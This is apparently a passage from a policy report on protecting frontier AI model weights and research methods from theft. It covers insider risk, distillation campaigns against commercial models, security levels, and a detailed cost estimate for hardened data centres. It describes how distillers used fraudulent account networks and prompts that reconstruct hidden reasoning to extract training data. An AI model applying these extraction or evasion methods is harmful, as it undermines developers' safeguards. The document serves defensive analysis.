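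Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States seem to want to stay. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. They could change their minds if employers treated them as suspects. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in 2022 after a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin. Even in Ding's case, the judge said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have acted if the case had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

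The benefit of excluding a group depends on how much more likely its members are to steal. Suppose a fifth of a company's researchers come from a rival state, and each is ten times as likely as a colleague to take secrets. Replacing them with other people would prevent about 64% of thefts. If they are only twice as likely, it would prevent about 17%, and the company would still lose a fifth of its researchers. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the real ratio. Both figures overstate the long-run benefit, because a foreign service that can't recruit its own citizens will try to recruit someone else, as the Russian dealer's link to Williams suggests.

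Excluding foreign nationals from all AI research therefore seems likely to do the United States more harm than good. A clearance rule makes much more sense for the few dozen people who can copy model weights or read a whole archive. Those jobs need careful administrators more than brilliant researchers, so a company could fill them from a smaller pool. The company would still need a government contract or a new law to restrict hiring this way safely, and it would have to keep everyone else, including citizens, away from the files.

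## What guarded buildings cannot protect

Even a company that keeps most of its employees away from its files has to let customers use its models, and a rival can learn from the answers. On 8 September 2026 the NSA (2026), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that Chinese companies were doing this to American models on an industrial scale, and named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens of output from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

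CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as writing that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce had rejected a similar accusation against Moonshot and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

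Anthropic gave more detail about its evidence in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), where it said it had traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip sales to China, but its claims are specific.

### What a rival can learn from answers

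To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the best answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They had a smaller OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to a Reuters review of Chinese documents reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

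In its original form, distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a stronger model, called the teacher, gives to each possible next word. If the teacher gives "cat" a 70% chance, "dog" 20% and "fox" 10%, a student with full access to the teacher learns all three numbers. Its training minimises −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to word *i*. A customer normally sees only the word the teacher chose, so a student trained on purchased answers can only minimise −log *q* for that word. It learns less from each answer and needs more of them. A thief with the weights could compute every probability and ask as many questions as the available chips allowed.

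Companies also hide most of a model's intermediate reasoning, which is valuable because another model can learn from it how to solve a problem. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The result may be a plausible reconstruction rather than Claude's actual reasoning, but it can still be good training material.

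Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by three companies: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model, and compares it with the 20 billion tokens of similar training material used for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, although Anthropic could count only the use of Claude that it detected.

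Distillation leaves out a lot that the weights contain. It transfers the skills that the questions cover, and answers from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse. Lambert also points out that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, so the student's developer still needs a lot of chips. According to Anthropic, the teacher's safeguards are also unlikely to carry over. A thief who had the weights would get all of the model's skills at once, without paying for training.

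People disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, data and model design. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three companies Anthropic named, yet has one of China's most powerful models.

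Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, also suggests that the US official's view is too simple. The US agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, among other models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and beat Fable 5 on some benchmarks, according to PC Watch. But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only five weeks before K3's release, which is very little time to train a model of that size from scratch. Moonshot probably used Fable 5's answers to improve a model it had already largely built, perhaps with help from older American models.

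### Why a company cannot seal a model it sells

Los Alamos can keep its bomb designs secret because a warhead deters an enemy without anyone outside seeing how it works. But an AI company earns money only when customers receive its model's answers, and a distiller can use those answers to train another model to imitate it. The data cap in the SL5 draft doesn't prevent this, because it is designed to let text through.

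Refusing Chinese customers is not enough either. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but resellers there offer access through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with those of ordinary customers. The roughly 24,000 accounts behind the campaigns Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges each. Spread over six months, that would be fewer than four a day, so a limit on each account would have to be impractically low to stop the copying.

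Companies can still defend themselves by checking their customers. Anthropic has tightened verification for its student, security research and startup programmes, which the fraudsters exploited most often. Companies can also look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details, synchronised traffic and thousands of variations on one narrow question. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

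The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. This would make the stolen training data less useful without clearly signaling to distillers that they should switch accounts. The Next Web objects that honest customers would sometimes get worse answers too. This objection is serious because honest customers far outnumber distillers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. If a detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it flags 21,600 fraudulent accounts and about 50,000 honest ones. A company should therefore reserve this measure for accounts with several independent warning signs.

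The law is less useful against distillation than it was against Linwei Ding. Sokhansanj argues that copyright and patents do not fit distillation, and that answers available to any customer are hardly trade secrets. The better legal case is against people who use false identities to regain access after a company bans them. Lohn told the congressional commission that it was unclear whether existing laws prohibit distillation.

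The strongest defence against distillation is to limit who can use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026, because distillers need to query it. However, limited release makes the weights more attractive to thieves. Lohn observed that China could not try out Mythos and would have to steal it to learn what it could do. A company that withholds a model therefore needs to guard the weights better than if it sold access widely.

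### How research methods get out

Algorithmic insights can leak even if no one hacks the company and it has no customers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal them, six of which they added to RAND's earlier work on weights. One is "shoulder surfing", or reading someone's screen in a café or on a train. Another is elicitation, in which a skilled questioner gets a researcher to reveal something during a friendly conversation. The list also includes former employees, who take what they know to their next job. The experts RAND consulted thought even an amateur could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

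The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret. If each person has an independent chance *q* of leaking it in a given year, a secret shared by *n* people stays secret for the year with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. At a 0.5% chance each, a method known to 20 researchers has a 90% chance of staying secret for a year, and one known to 200 has a 37% chance. Compartmentalisation helps by reducing *n*, but many methods are useless until a large number of engineers apply them.

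Some insights become visible as soon as a product is on sale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Competitors could see that this approach worked and try to reproduce it, even without knowing how the first developer trained its model.

Better methods have added a roughly threefold gain in effective computing power each year, on top of about fivefold annual growth in the computing used to train frontier models. A rival whose methods are two years old therefore needs about nine times as many chips to get the same result. This makes better methods especially valuable to Chinese companies, which have trouble buying advanced chips. But the threefold estimate includes many improvements that their inventors published, so stealing one company's secrets would provide only part of the gain.

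Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five Insight Security Levels, matched to the same attackers as RAND's levels for weights. Each level includes the measures below it:

| Level and attacker | Examples of added measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| 1: amateurs | Monitoring of important devices, private test versions of AI models | Very small |
| 2: opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers | Small |
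| 3: criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices or removable drives, screening of new staff | Noticeable |
| 4: ordinary state operations | Isolated networks, soundproof rooms, review of publications, reports on relationships, limits on foreign travel | Severe |
| 5: a leading state's top priorities | Cleared staff, no remote work, nobody in two top compartments, on-site living quarters | Resembles wartime Los Alamos |

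Level 4 also includes "canary traps", false information that a company plants to reveal who is leaking. It bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. An internal assistant that can read the whole codebase is also risky, because it may reveal one team's secrets to another.

The RAND group does not say which insights deserve which level of security. Its experts mostly agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the physical measures at the top. Those from intelligence agencies tended to think shielded rooms were essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost. Only one of the 20 participants was an expert in AI research, so the study is much better evidence about how spies work than about how much security would slow research.

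Level 3 looks like a sensible standard for most unpublished methods at a frontier company. It would have blocked some of the routes Ding used, and many defence contractors already work this way. The strictest rules make sense only for a few insights that would stay valuable for years. If rivals are likely to discover a method independently within months, keeping its inventors at home and off the internet would do more harm than good.

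### What openness contributes

Frontier companies owe much of their success to research that others published. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. Google's managers might reasonably regret helping to create one of the company's strongest competitors, but the public got faster progress and a choice of suppliers.

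Safety research is hard to separate from commercially valuable research. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind jointly published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Later versions made language models better at following instructions and less likely to produce harmful answers, and made chatbots far more useful as products. A company that published only work without commercial value would have kept this method secret, and other developers would not have had it as a safety tool.

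Outside testers also need to use models in ways that security staff find suspicious. A researcher checking whether a model helps with dangerous requests may send thousands of similar questions, much like a distiller, who collects a model's answers to train another model. If the company secretly weakens the answers, the researcher may conclude that the model is less capable than it is. The agencies recommend telling legitimate researchers about any changes, but the company has to know who they are first. Registering testers in advance would solve most of this problem for established groups, but it would work less well for a student or journalist who wants to check a company's claims without asking its permission.

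Researchers have already lost access to some material because of secrecy. Google once let users see Gemini's reasoning, and early studies of reasoning models used it. The company then hid the reasoning, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, let outsiders do the most. Scientists can examine a model's internals, and businesses can run it on their own servers without sending private data to an AI company. Chinese developers now lead in open-weight models, according to Lohn. Qwen, a Chinese model family, accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, according to figures in Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The American company Thinking Machines used output from a model by Moonshot, a Chinese company, to help train its own.

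Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them or stop people from removing the safeguards. According to an analysis cited in Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Russian military developers have adapted the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek for use in Ukraine on networks with no outside connection. No American company could have prevented this by guarding its own buildings, though less distillation of American models might have made the Chinese models weaker.

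Tighter secrecy would therefore harm some kinds of openness more than others. Companies could keep detailed training methods private and still publish safety results, admit outside testers and release older models. Rules like those at level 4 would slow even this, because someone would have to review every paper and conference talk. Small companies and universities would suffer most, since they can't replace published research with large private programmes. The wartime patent orders similarly delayed follow-up inventions.

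### Whether guarding the weights is still worthwhile

Guarding the weights is pointless for many models already on sale, because rivals can copy their answers, hire their developers and download something nearly as good. Lohn says Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders. Spending years building military-grade security for a model that rivals will match in six months would be a poor investment.

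But the other routes are slower and less complete than stealing the weights. Distillers have to query the model for weeks or months, which gives the company a chance to notice them. Someone who learns a training method still needs chips, data and engineers. A state that steals the weights can use the whole model the same day, without safeguards, and the company can't cut it off.

The earlier a thief takes a model's weights, the longer the thief's advantage lasts. Suppose rivals match a model six months after its release. A thief who takes the weights five months after release gains a one-month lead, while one who takes them four months before release gains ten months. If the company keeps the model for its own research and never releases it, distillers can't start, and the thief's advantage may last much longer. During that time a hostile state could use the model to find flaws in other countries'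 computers or to speed up its own AI research.

A company should therefore put its strictest protection around unreleased models and relax it as rivals catch up. The SL5 draft's small weight enclaves suit this approach because only the newest models have to be inside. Stealing a model remains worthwhile for some time after its release if rivals' models are good only at certain tasks. Lambert thinks Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to American ones than they are, so a company should test a rival's model on the company's own hardest work before treating the two as equal. It should also check whether the old weights would reveal training methods it still uses in the new model.

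## An estimate of the cost for one large AI campus

Strict protection for unreleased models makes sense only if it costs less than the thefts it prevents. Nobody appears to have published a full price for SL4 or SL5. The closest is Nevo's remark in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that building full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions" of dollars. Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight theft, gives no breakdown, and the figure probably includes the chips. A campus that supplies one gigawatt to its computers holds about 8,000 server racks. At $4 million a rack, the price assumed in MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the racks cost $32 billion before any extra security.

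The added cost of security has four main parts:

yearly cost = 0.13 × added construction + guards, vetting and security staff + 0.13 × loss from delay + research slowdown × research budget

The factor of 0.13 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Multiplying a one-off building cost by 0.13 gives a yearly cost that includes the return investors expect, so a $1 billion building costs $130 million a year. The loss from opening late is also one-off, so the formula converts it to a yearly cost in the same way.

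This estimate is for a new one-gigawatt research campus in the United States, with 1,000 research staff in 20,000 square metres of offices. The offices could be in another city.

### The price of a secure office

The US military estimates the cost of building a SCIF by adding percentages to the cost of an ordinary office. For a large site in the United States, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) adds 40% for the site's size and for labour. It adds another 30% for soundproofing or 100% for radio shielding, so a shielded office costs 140% more to build than an ordinary one.

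Security during construction, including people who watch the builders, costs a further 90 to 130%. In the Army's worked example, a 700-square-metre SCIF inside a brigade headquarters, this security costs $1.7 million, compared with $1.5 million for the extra building work.

The Department of Defense's *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026) gives an example of an ordinary military office that costs $503 per square foot, or about $5,400 per square metre. With the Army's percentages, a large shielded SCIF would cost about $18,000 to $20,000 per square metre.

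Figures from the trade press are much lower. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) gives a range equivalent to $3,800 to $10,800 per square metre, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* says the cost often exceeds $5,400. These figures are probably mostly for fitting out rooms in existing buildings, often without full shielding, so a company converting offices it already has might pay less than the Army's method suggests.

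But the Army's percentages could also be too low. The guidance expired in 2014, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes the latest SCIF rules, which target radio and electromagnetic spying, as the largest update since 2010. The standard office prices in the Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) also leave out cybersecurity, electronic security systems and some design costs.

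The extra cost for 20,000 square metres is about $160 million without shielding, or $290 million with shielding and the closest supervision of builders. A middle value is $270 million.

### Why a data hall is harder to shield

The data halls on this campus would be harder to shield than an office, where builders line the walls with metal, fit special doors and filter a modest number of power and data lines. The halls take in a gigawatt of electricity and must remove nearly all of it as heat. Every power cable, air duct, cooling pipe and optical fibre needs an opening in the metal, and each opening can let signals out. The cooling water can also carry electrical signals and sound.

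MIRI, a research institute that studies how to verify AI treaties, notes that some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels over much of the frequency range in the SL5 draft. Matching that around AI racks would be difficult because the racks need airflow, heavy power cables and many fibres. The power filters have to block signals without wasting much electricity, and manufacturers mostly make them to order.

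MIRI proposes a cheaper combination of sheet-metal enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors. It estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, or up to $150 million for the whole campus. This design is meant for treaty inspectors and tolerates leaks of a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, a 2-terabyte model would take about a century to leak, or two years if it were compressed to 40 gigabytes. But a ten-page description of a training method would leak in under a minute, and an encryption key almost instantly. Full shielding is therefore more useful for protecting keys and algorithmic insights than for protecting weights.

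The middle value uses an expert's estimate, quoted in the trade magazine Interference Technology, that protecting a new data centre against an electromagnetic pulse adds 5 to 8% to its building cost. That protection is meant to keep energy out rather than in, but it uses similar enclosures, filters and doors. An unsigned web page, *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, puts the building cost without servers at $8 million to $20 million per megawatt, with a central value of $12.5 million. At that central value, a one-gigawatt campus would cost $12.5 billion to build, and 8% of that is $1 billion. Neither source is strong, so this figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

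Applying the Army's 140% to the structure, site and land, which the web page puts at up to $4 million per megawatt, gives a high value of $5.6 billion. Applying it to the whole building cost would add $17.5 billion, but that makes little sense because most of the money goes on transformers, generators and cooling equipment, which shielding does not make twice as expensive.

Someone also has to watch the people building the halls. The Army's guidance sets observation levels of 9, 12.5 or 25%, depending on the threat. If these levels mean one watcher for every 11, 8 or 4 builders, and each watcher costs $200,000 a year, watching 5,000 builders for two years would cost about $180 million, $250 million or $500 million.

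| Added construction | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure offices | $160 million | $270 million | $290 million |
| Shielding the data halls | $150 million | $1 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Watching the builders of the halls | $180 million | $250 million | $500 million |
| Total | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Yearly cost | $0.06 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.83 billion |

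Shielded cabinets would cost more per year if the company had to replace them along with the servers. Applying the factor of 0.24 that Epoch AI uses for servers would add $110 million a year to the middle case if cabinets accounted for all of the $1 billion.

### Guards, vetting and security staff

Few prices for these staff are public, so the next table is based largely on assumed staff numbers and pay. Each round-the-clock guard post needs about five people. The low case has ten posts, the current minimum at a nuclear plant. The middle case has 40 and the high case has 100.

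| Yearly cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards at $150,000 each | 50 people, $8 million | 200 people, $30 million | 500 people, $75 million |
| Security engineers and investigators at $500,000 each | 100 people, $50 million | 200 people, $100 million | 500 people, $250 million |
| Escorts at $200,000 each | None | 150 people, $30 million | 250 people, $50 million |
| Background checks | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
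| Work lost while new staff wait for access | $17 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Total | $80 million | $215 million | $480 million |

The low case has no escorts because the company vets everyone to the highest level. In the other two cases, only a quarter of the researchers are vetted to that level, and each escort watches five people in the middle case and three in the high case. The last row is again based on $1 million a year for each new employee, who produces half the normal output while awaiting access. The company hires 100 people a year in the low case, 150 in the middle case and 300 in the high case. They wait four months for access in the low case and eight months in the other two.

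These totals leave out the cost of false alarms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain a break-in. Epoch AI estimates that running the campus costs about $23 million a day, so stopping everything for a week to investigate a strange login would waste about $160 million of computing.

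### The cost of opening late

A year's delay costs a typical 100-megawatt US data centre about $550 million, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). Doubling the site's electricity price would cost less. The loss is smaller than the revenue the site would have earned in that time because most of that revenue is delayed rather than lost. A three-month delay costs the site about $178 million in lifetime value, although it initially brings in nearly $200 million a month.

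If a year's delay costs at least $500 million at 100 megawatts, three months at one gigawatt would proportionally cost about $1.3 billion. Scaling up the study's three-month figure gives $1.8 billion, which is the better middle value because it doesn't depend on every month of delay costing the same.

Both figures are rough because a gigawatt campus differs from ten smaller ones. It usually opens in stages, so a problem with one hall need not delay the others. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 megawatts running after 13 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also value the computing at current market prices, which a very large amount of new capacity might lower. But a company that uses the campus to develop its next model could lose much more than rent if a competitor finishes first.

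The length of the delay is also uncertain. According to Area Development, SCIFs typically take 12 to 18 months to accredit, and this could double under the new rules. A large American data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation. If accreditation ran alongside construction, even 18 months might cause little delay, but 36 months could delay the opening by a year. Self-certification under the SL5 draft should be faster.

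A delay of one month costs about $0.6 billion, three months $1.8 billion and a year $5.5 billion. Spread over the life of the campus, these come to about $0.08 billion, $0.23 billion and $0.72 billion a year.

### The cost of slower research

For a campus used only for research, the research budget is at least the cost of running the campus plus the researchers' pay. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, including the chips and buildings. That falls to $7 billion if the servers last seven years and rises to $13 billion if they last three. Adding $1 billion for 1,000 researchers gives a budget of $9.5 billion, with a range of $8 billion to $14 billion depending on how long the servers last.

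The evidence from Los Alamos shows that security can slow research, but it isn't enough to reliably estimate by how much. Time spent waiting gives a rough range. A researcher who waits an hour before each two-hour experiment runs a third fewer experiments. If such waits affect 15% of the campus's research, the overall slowdown is 5%. If they affect 45%, the slowdown is 15%, and if they affect 90%, it is 30%.

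The resulting yearly costs are $0.4 billion, $1.4 billion and $4.2 billion if chips do nothing useful while researchers wait. A well-run company would give the chips other work, and a long training run would continue in any case, so the real loss of computing could be much smaller. However, research is valued here only at what it costs. If a few months' lead is worth more than the budget that produced it, the slowdown costs more than estimated here.

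### What the total looks like

| Yearly cost in billions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added construction | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Guards, vetting and security staff | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Delay | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Research slowdown | 0.40 | 1.43 | 4.20 |
| Total | 0.6 | 2.1 | 6.2 |

The middle total is about a quarter of what the campus costs to run. The low column is closer to what SL4 might cost, because it is based on unshielded offices, only cheap protection around the racks and few researchers waiting for approval.

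Slower research makes up about two thirds of the total in every column. The late opening would matter more to a company that counted the whole loss from it in the first year. In the middle case, that company's first-year cost would be about $3.6 billion, half of it from the late opening.

A company that wants to save money should therefore look for savings in its approval process before its physical security. In the middle case, cutting the wait for approval from an hour to 15 minutes would reduce the slowdown from 15% to 5% and save about $950 million a year. That is more than twice the combined yearly cost of construction and security staff. Even if the company needed 500 more reviewers at $500,000 each, it would save $700 million a year.

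It could also postpone much of the cost. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety policies, argues that a company can't wait until it needs SL5 to switch, because that would probably be "prohibitively expensive". Area Development says that retrofitting a SCIF to meet new rules can mean stripping it back to its bare shell. The SL5 draft proposes preparing the buildings early. In the middle case, construction and delay cost about $430 million a year, a fifth of the total. The company could pay that now and put off most of the slowdown until it activates the stricter rules.

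America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The added construction cost in the middle case is 0.2% of that, so they could afford to secure several campuses. But the companies that own the buildings don't always train the models. Anthropic, for example, uses a huge Amazon site in Indiana. If Amazon paid for the shielding there, Anthropic would still bear most of the cost of slower research.

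The cost of the US government's classification system provides a check on the scale of this estimate. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the system, it cost the government $18.39 billion and private companies another $1.49 billion in the 2017 financial year, apparently the last year with a published total. The government's costs had almost doubled since 2009, according to FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018).

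The official total counts money spent on security, so it should be compared with the campus's spending on construction and security staff. In the middle case, these cost about $0.4 billion a year, or 2% of the total for the whole country. That seems plausible for one very large site, but it is a lot per person. About four million people were eligible for classified information in 2017, so the national total is roughly $5,000 per person, while the campus would spend more than $400,000 per researcher. Much of the difference arises because the campus also has to protect $32 billion of machines, while many people with clearances rarely enter a shielded room. But the estimates for guards and shielding may also be too high.

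### When protection pays for itself

Suppose protection costs *C* a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by Δ*p*, and a theft would cause a loss of *L*. Protection is worth its cost if Δ*p* is greater than *C* / *L*. If it costs $2 billion a year and a theft would cause a loss of $50 billion, it has to lower the yearly chance of theft by more than 4 percentage points, for example from 7% to less than 3%.

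| Yearly cost | Loss of $10 billion | Loss of $50 billion | Loss of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 billion | 6 points | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |
| $2 billion | 20 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| $6 billion | 60 points | 12 points | 3 points |

Spending $2 billion a year to avoid a $50 billion loss is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 4 percentage points. If a company's yearly risk is 3%, even perfect protection would cost more than the losses it prevents on average. If the protection stops only half of all attempts, the risk has to be above 8% for the spending to be worthwhile. Nobody outside the intelligence services can say with much confidence whether the risk to a leading company is 1% or 20%.

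The reduction also depends on what the company does at its other sites. Suppose it keeps the same weights at five sites, each with an independent 2% yearly chance of theft. The chance of a theft from at least one site is then 9.6% a year. Making one site perfectly secure lowers this only to 7.8%, less than half the reduction needed. If the company instead kept its only copy at the secure site, the spending would easily pay for itself. Securing just one of the five sites is even less worthwhile if a thief can choose the weakest.

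Testing each measure separately is also better than accepting or rejecting the whole package. Shielding the data halls costs $130 million a year in the middle case, so if the loss would be $50 billion, it only has to lower the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point to break even. The rules that slow research have to lower the risk by nearly 3 points. A company might reasonably build the shielding and cap its outgoing data but apply the approval rules to only a few models.

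The answer may differ for the company and for society, because the company bears only part of the harm. After the NSA's hacking tools were stolen, hospitals and shipping firms paid for much of the damage. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in a future war. The flaw would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. AI Lab Watch adds that a developer whose model can be stolen immediately has less freedom to slow down for safety, because others could use the stolen model to overtake it.

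If a theft would cost the company $10 billion and society as a whole $50 billion, security costing $2 billion a year is worthwhile for the company only if it cuts the annual chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points. For society, a cut of 4 points is enough. If the cut is between 4 and 20 points, the company could reasonably refuse to pay for security that would benefit society overall, and competition makes that refusal more likely.

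But the loss to society is not always larger than the company's. If a thief only uses a stolen model to sell a cheaper chatbot, customers gain some of what the company loses. Security that slows the company's research may also harm society less than it harms the company, because competitors can make some of the same discoveries. The gap between society's loss from a theft and the company's is likely to be widest for models that could help a hostile state attack computer networks or build weapons, and narrowest for models only slightly better than what anyone can already download.

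## Proposals for government-backed protection and the arguments over them

The theft of an AI model can harm society much more than it harms the company that owned it, which gives governments a reason to step in. Since 2024, several groups have proposed ways for the US government to do this. Some want it to build secure facilities, and others want it to offer companies benefits in return for better security. The administration has so far preferred voluntary standards and promises.

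### Who would build, pay and inspect

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most demanding proposal in June 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his widely read essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wants models trained and run in air-gapped data centres with guards and fortifications like those of the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in SCIFs, undergo extreme vetting and have less freedom to leave their jobs. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the NSA or a similar body would keep trying to break in. Taken literally, the air gap would prevent companies from selling protected models over the internet.

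Aschenbrenner leaves open who would pay, but he thinks the plan needs a government because only a government can vet staff intensively and threaten them with prison for leaks. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made stealing them its top priority. The expert thought getting the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project.

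Nevo proposes a national sprint of two to three years, coordinated by the White House, to make SL5 possible. Agencies would release some of the anti-tampering technology they have kept to themselves and fund research on safer chips and software. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would first build small pilot centres that only run finished models. In an emergency, these centres could also house a model found to be dangerous after training. The government would then build full-scale sites, which it would own and run in partnership with companies, as it does with the national laboratories.

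Nevo's plan has the strictest inspections. Every quarter, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and an insider's login details. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Taxpayers would presumably pay for most of the secure buildings, and companies would have to move in only once their models became important enough to national security.

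The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes "special compute zones", where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, companies would have to invest in security. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, similarly asked the White House to make privileged access to the power grid conditional on verifiable protection against foreign theft.

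This trade could pay for some kinds of security but not others. Opening a one-gigawatt campus a year sooner is worth an estimated $0.7 billion or so a year. That would cover secure buildings, guards and vetting, which cost about $0.4 billion in the middle case, but not the $1.4 billion lost to slower research. A company might therefore accept shielded walls in return for a quick permit but still resist rules that make its researchers wait for approval.

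Official policy has moved more slowly. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A year later, NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, Special Publication 800-239, which lists model theft and insiders among the main threats and warns that AI agents can also act as insiders. It suggests that companies log customers' questions and the model's answers to detect distillation. The draft is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, meant to prepare for later guidelines, and companies would not have to follow it or undergo inspections.

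*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts, suggests that NIST develop a security standard that begins with today's best practice and later adds levels meant to stop attacks by states. Governments could then require a given level from their suppliers or from companies that export AI technology. IAPS also wants companies to report break-ins and near misses, which would have covered the 2023 intrusion that OpenAI did not report to the FBI.

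*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) addresses its proposals to the president and starts from the position that lab security is a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". The Pentagon has put the emphasis on the companies. In June its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that they have a responsibility to safeguard their models, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026).

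### Whether the White House accord covers theft

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on frontier AI. The accord is voluntary but "morally binding", and calls for controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Congress could later turn it into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

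Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

In early December it was still unclear whether those standards would cover the theft of weights. Press summaries describe the accord as a way to govern model safety, and an auditor could confirm that a model behaves well without checking whether a spy could copy it. Covering theft too would be fairly easy, since the companies are hiring auditors anyway. To be useful, the standards would have to specify the kind of attacker a company must withstand, include the cloud providers that hold its weights, and let auditors test the defences instead of only reading about them.

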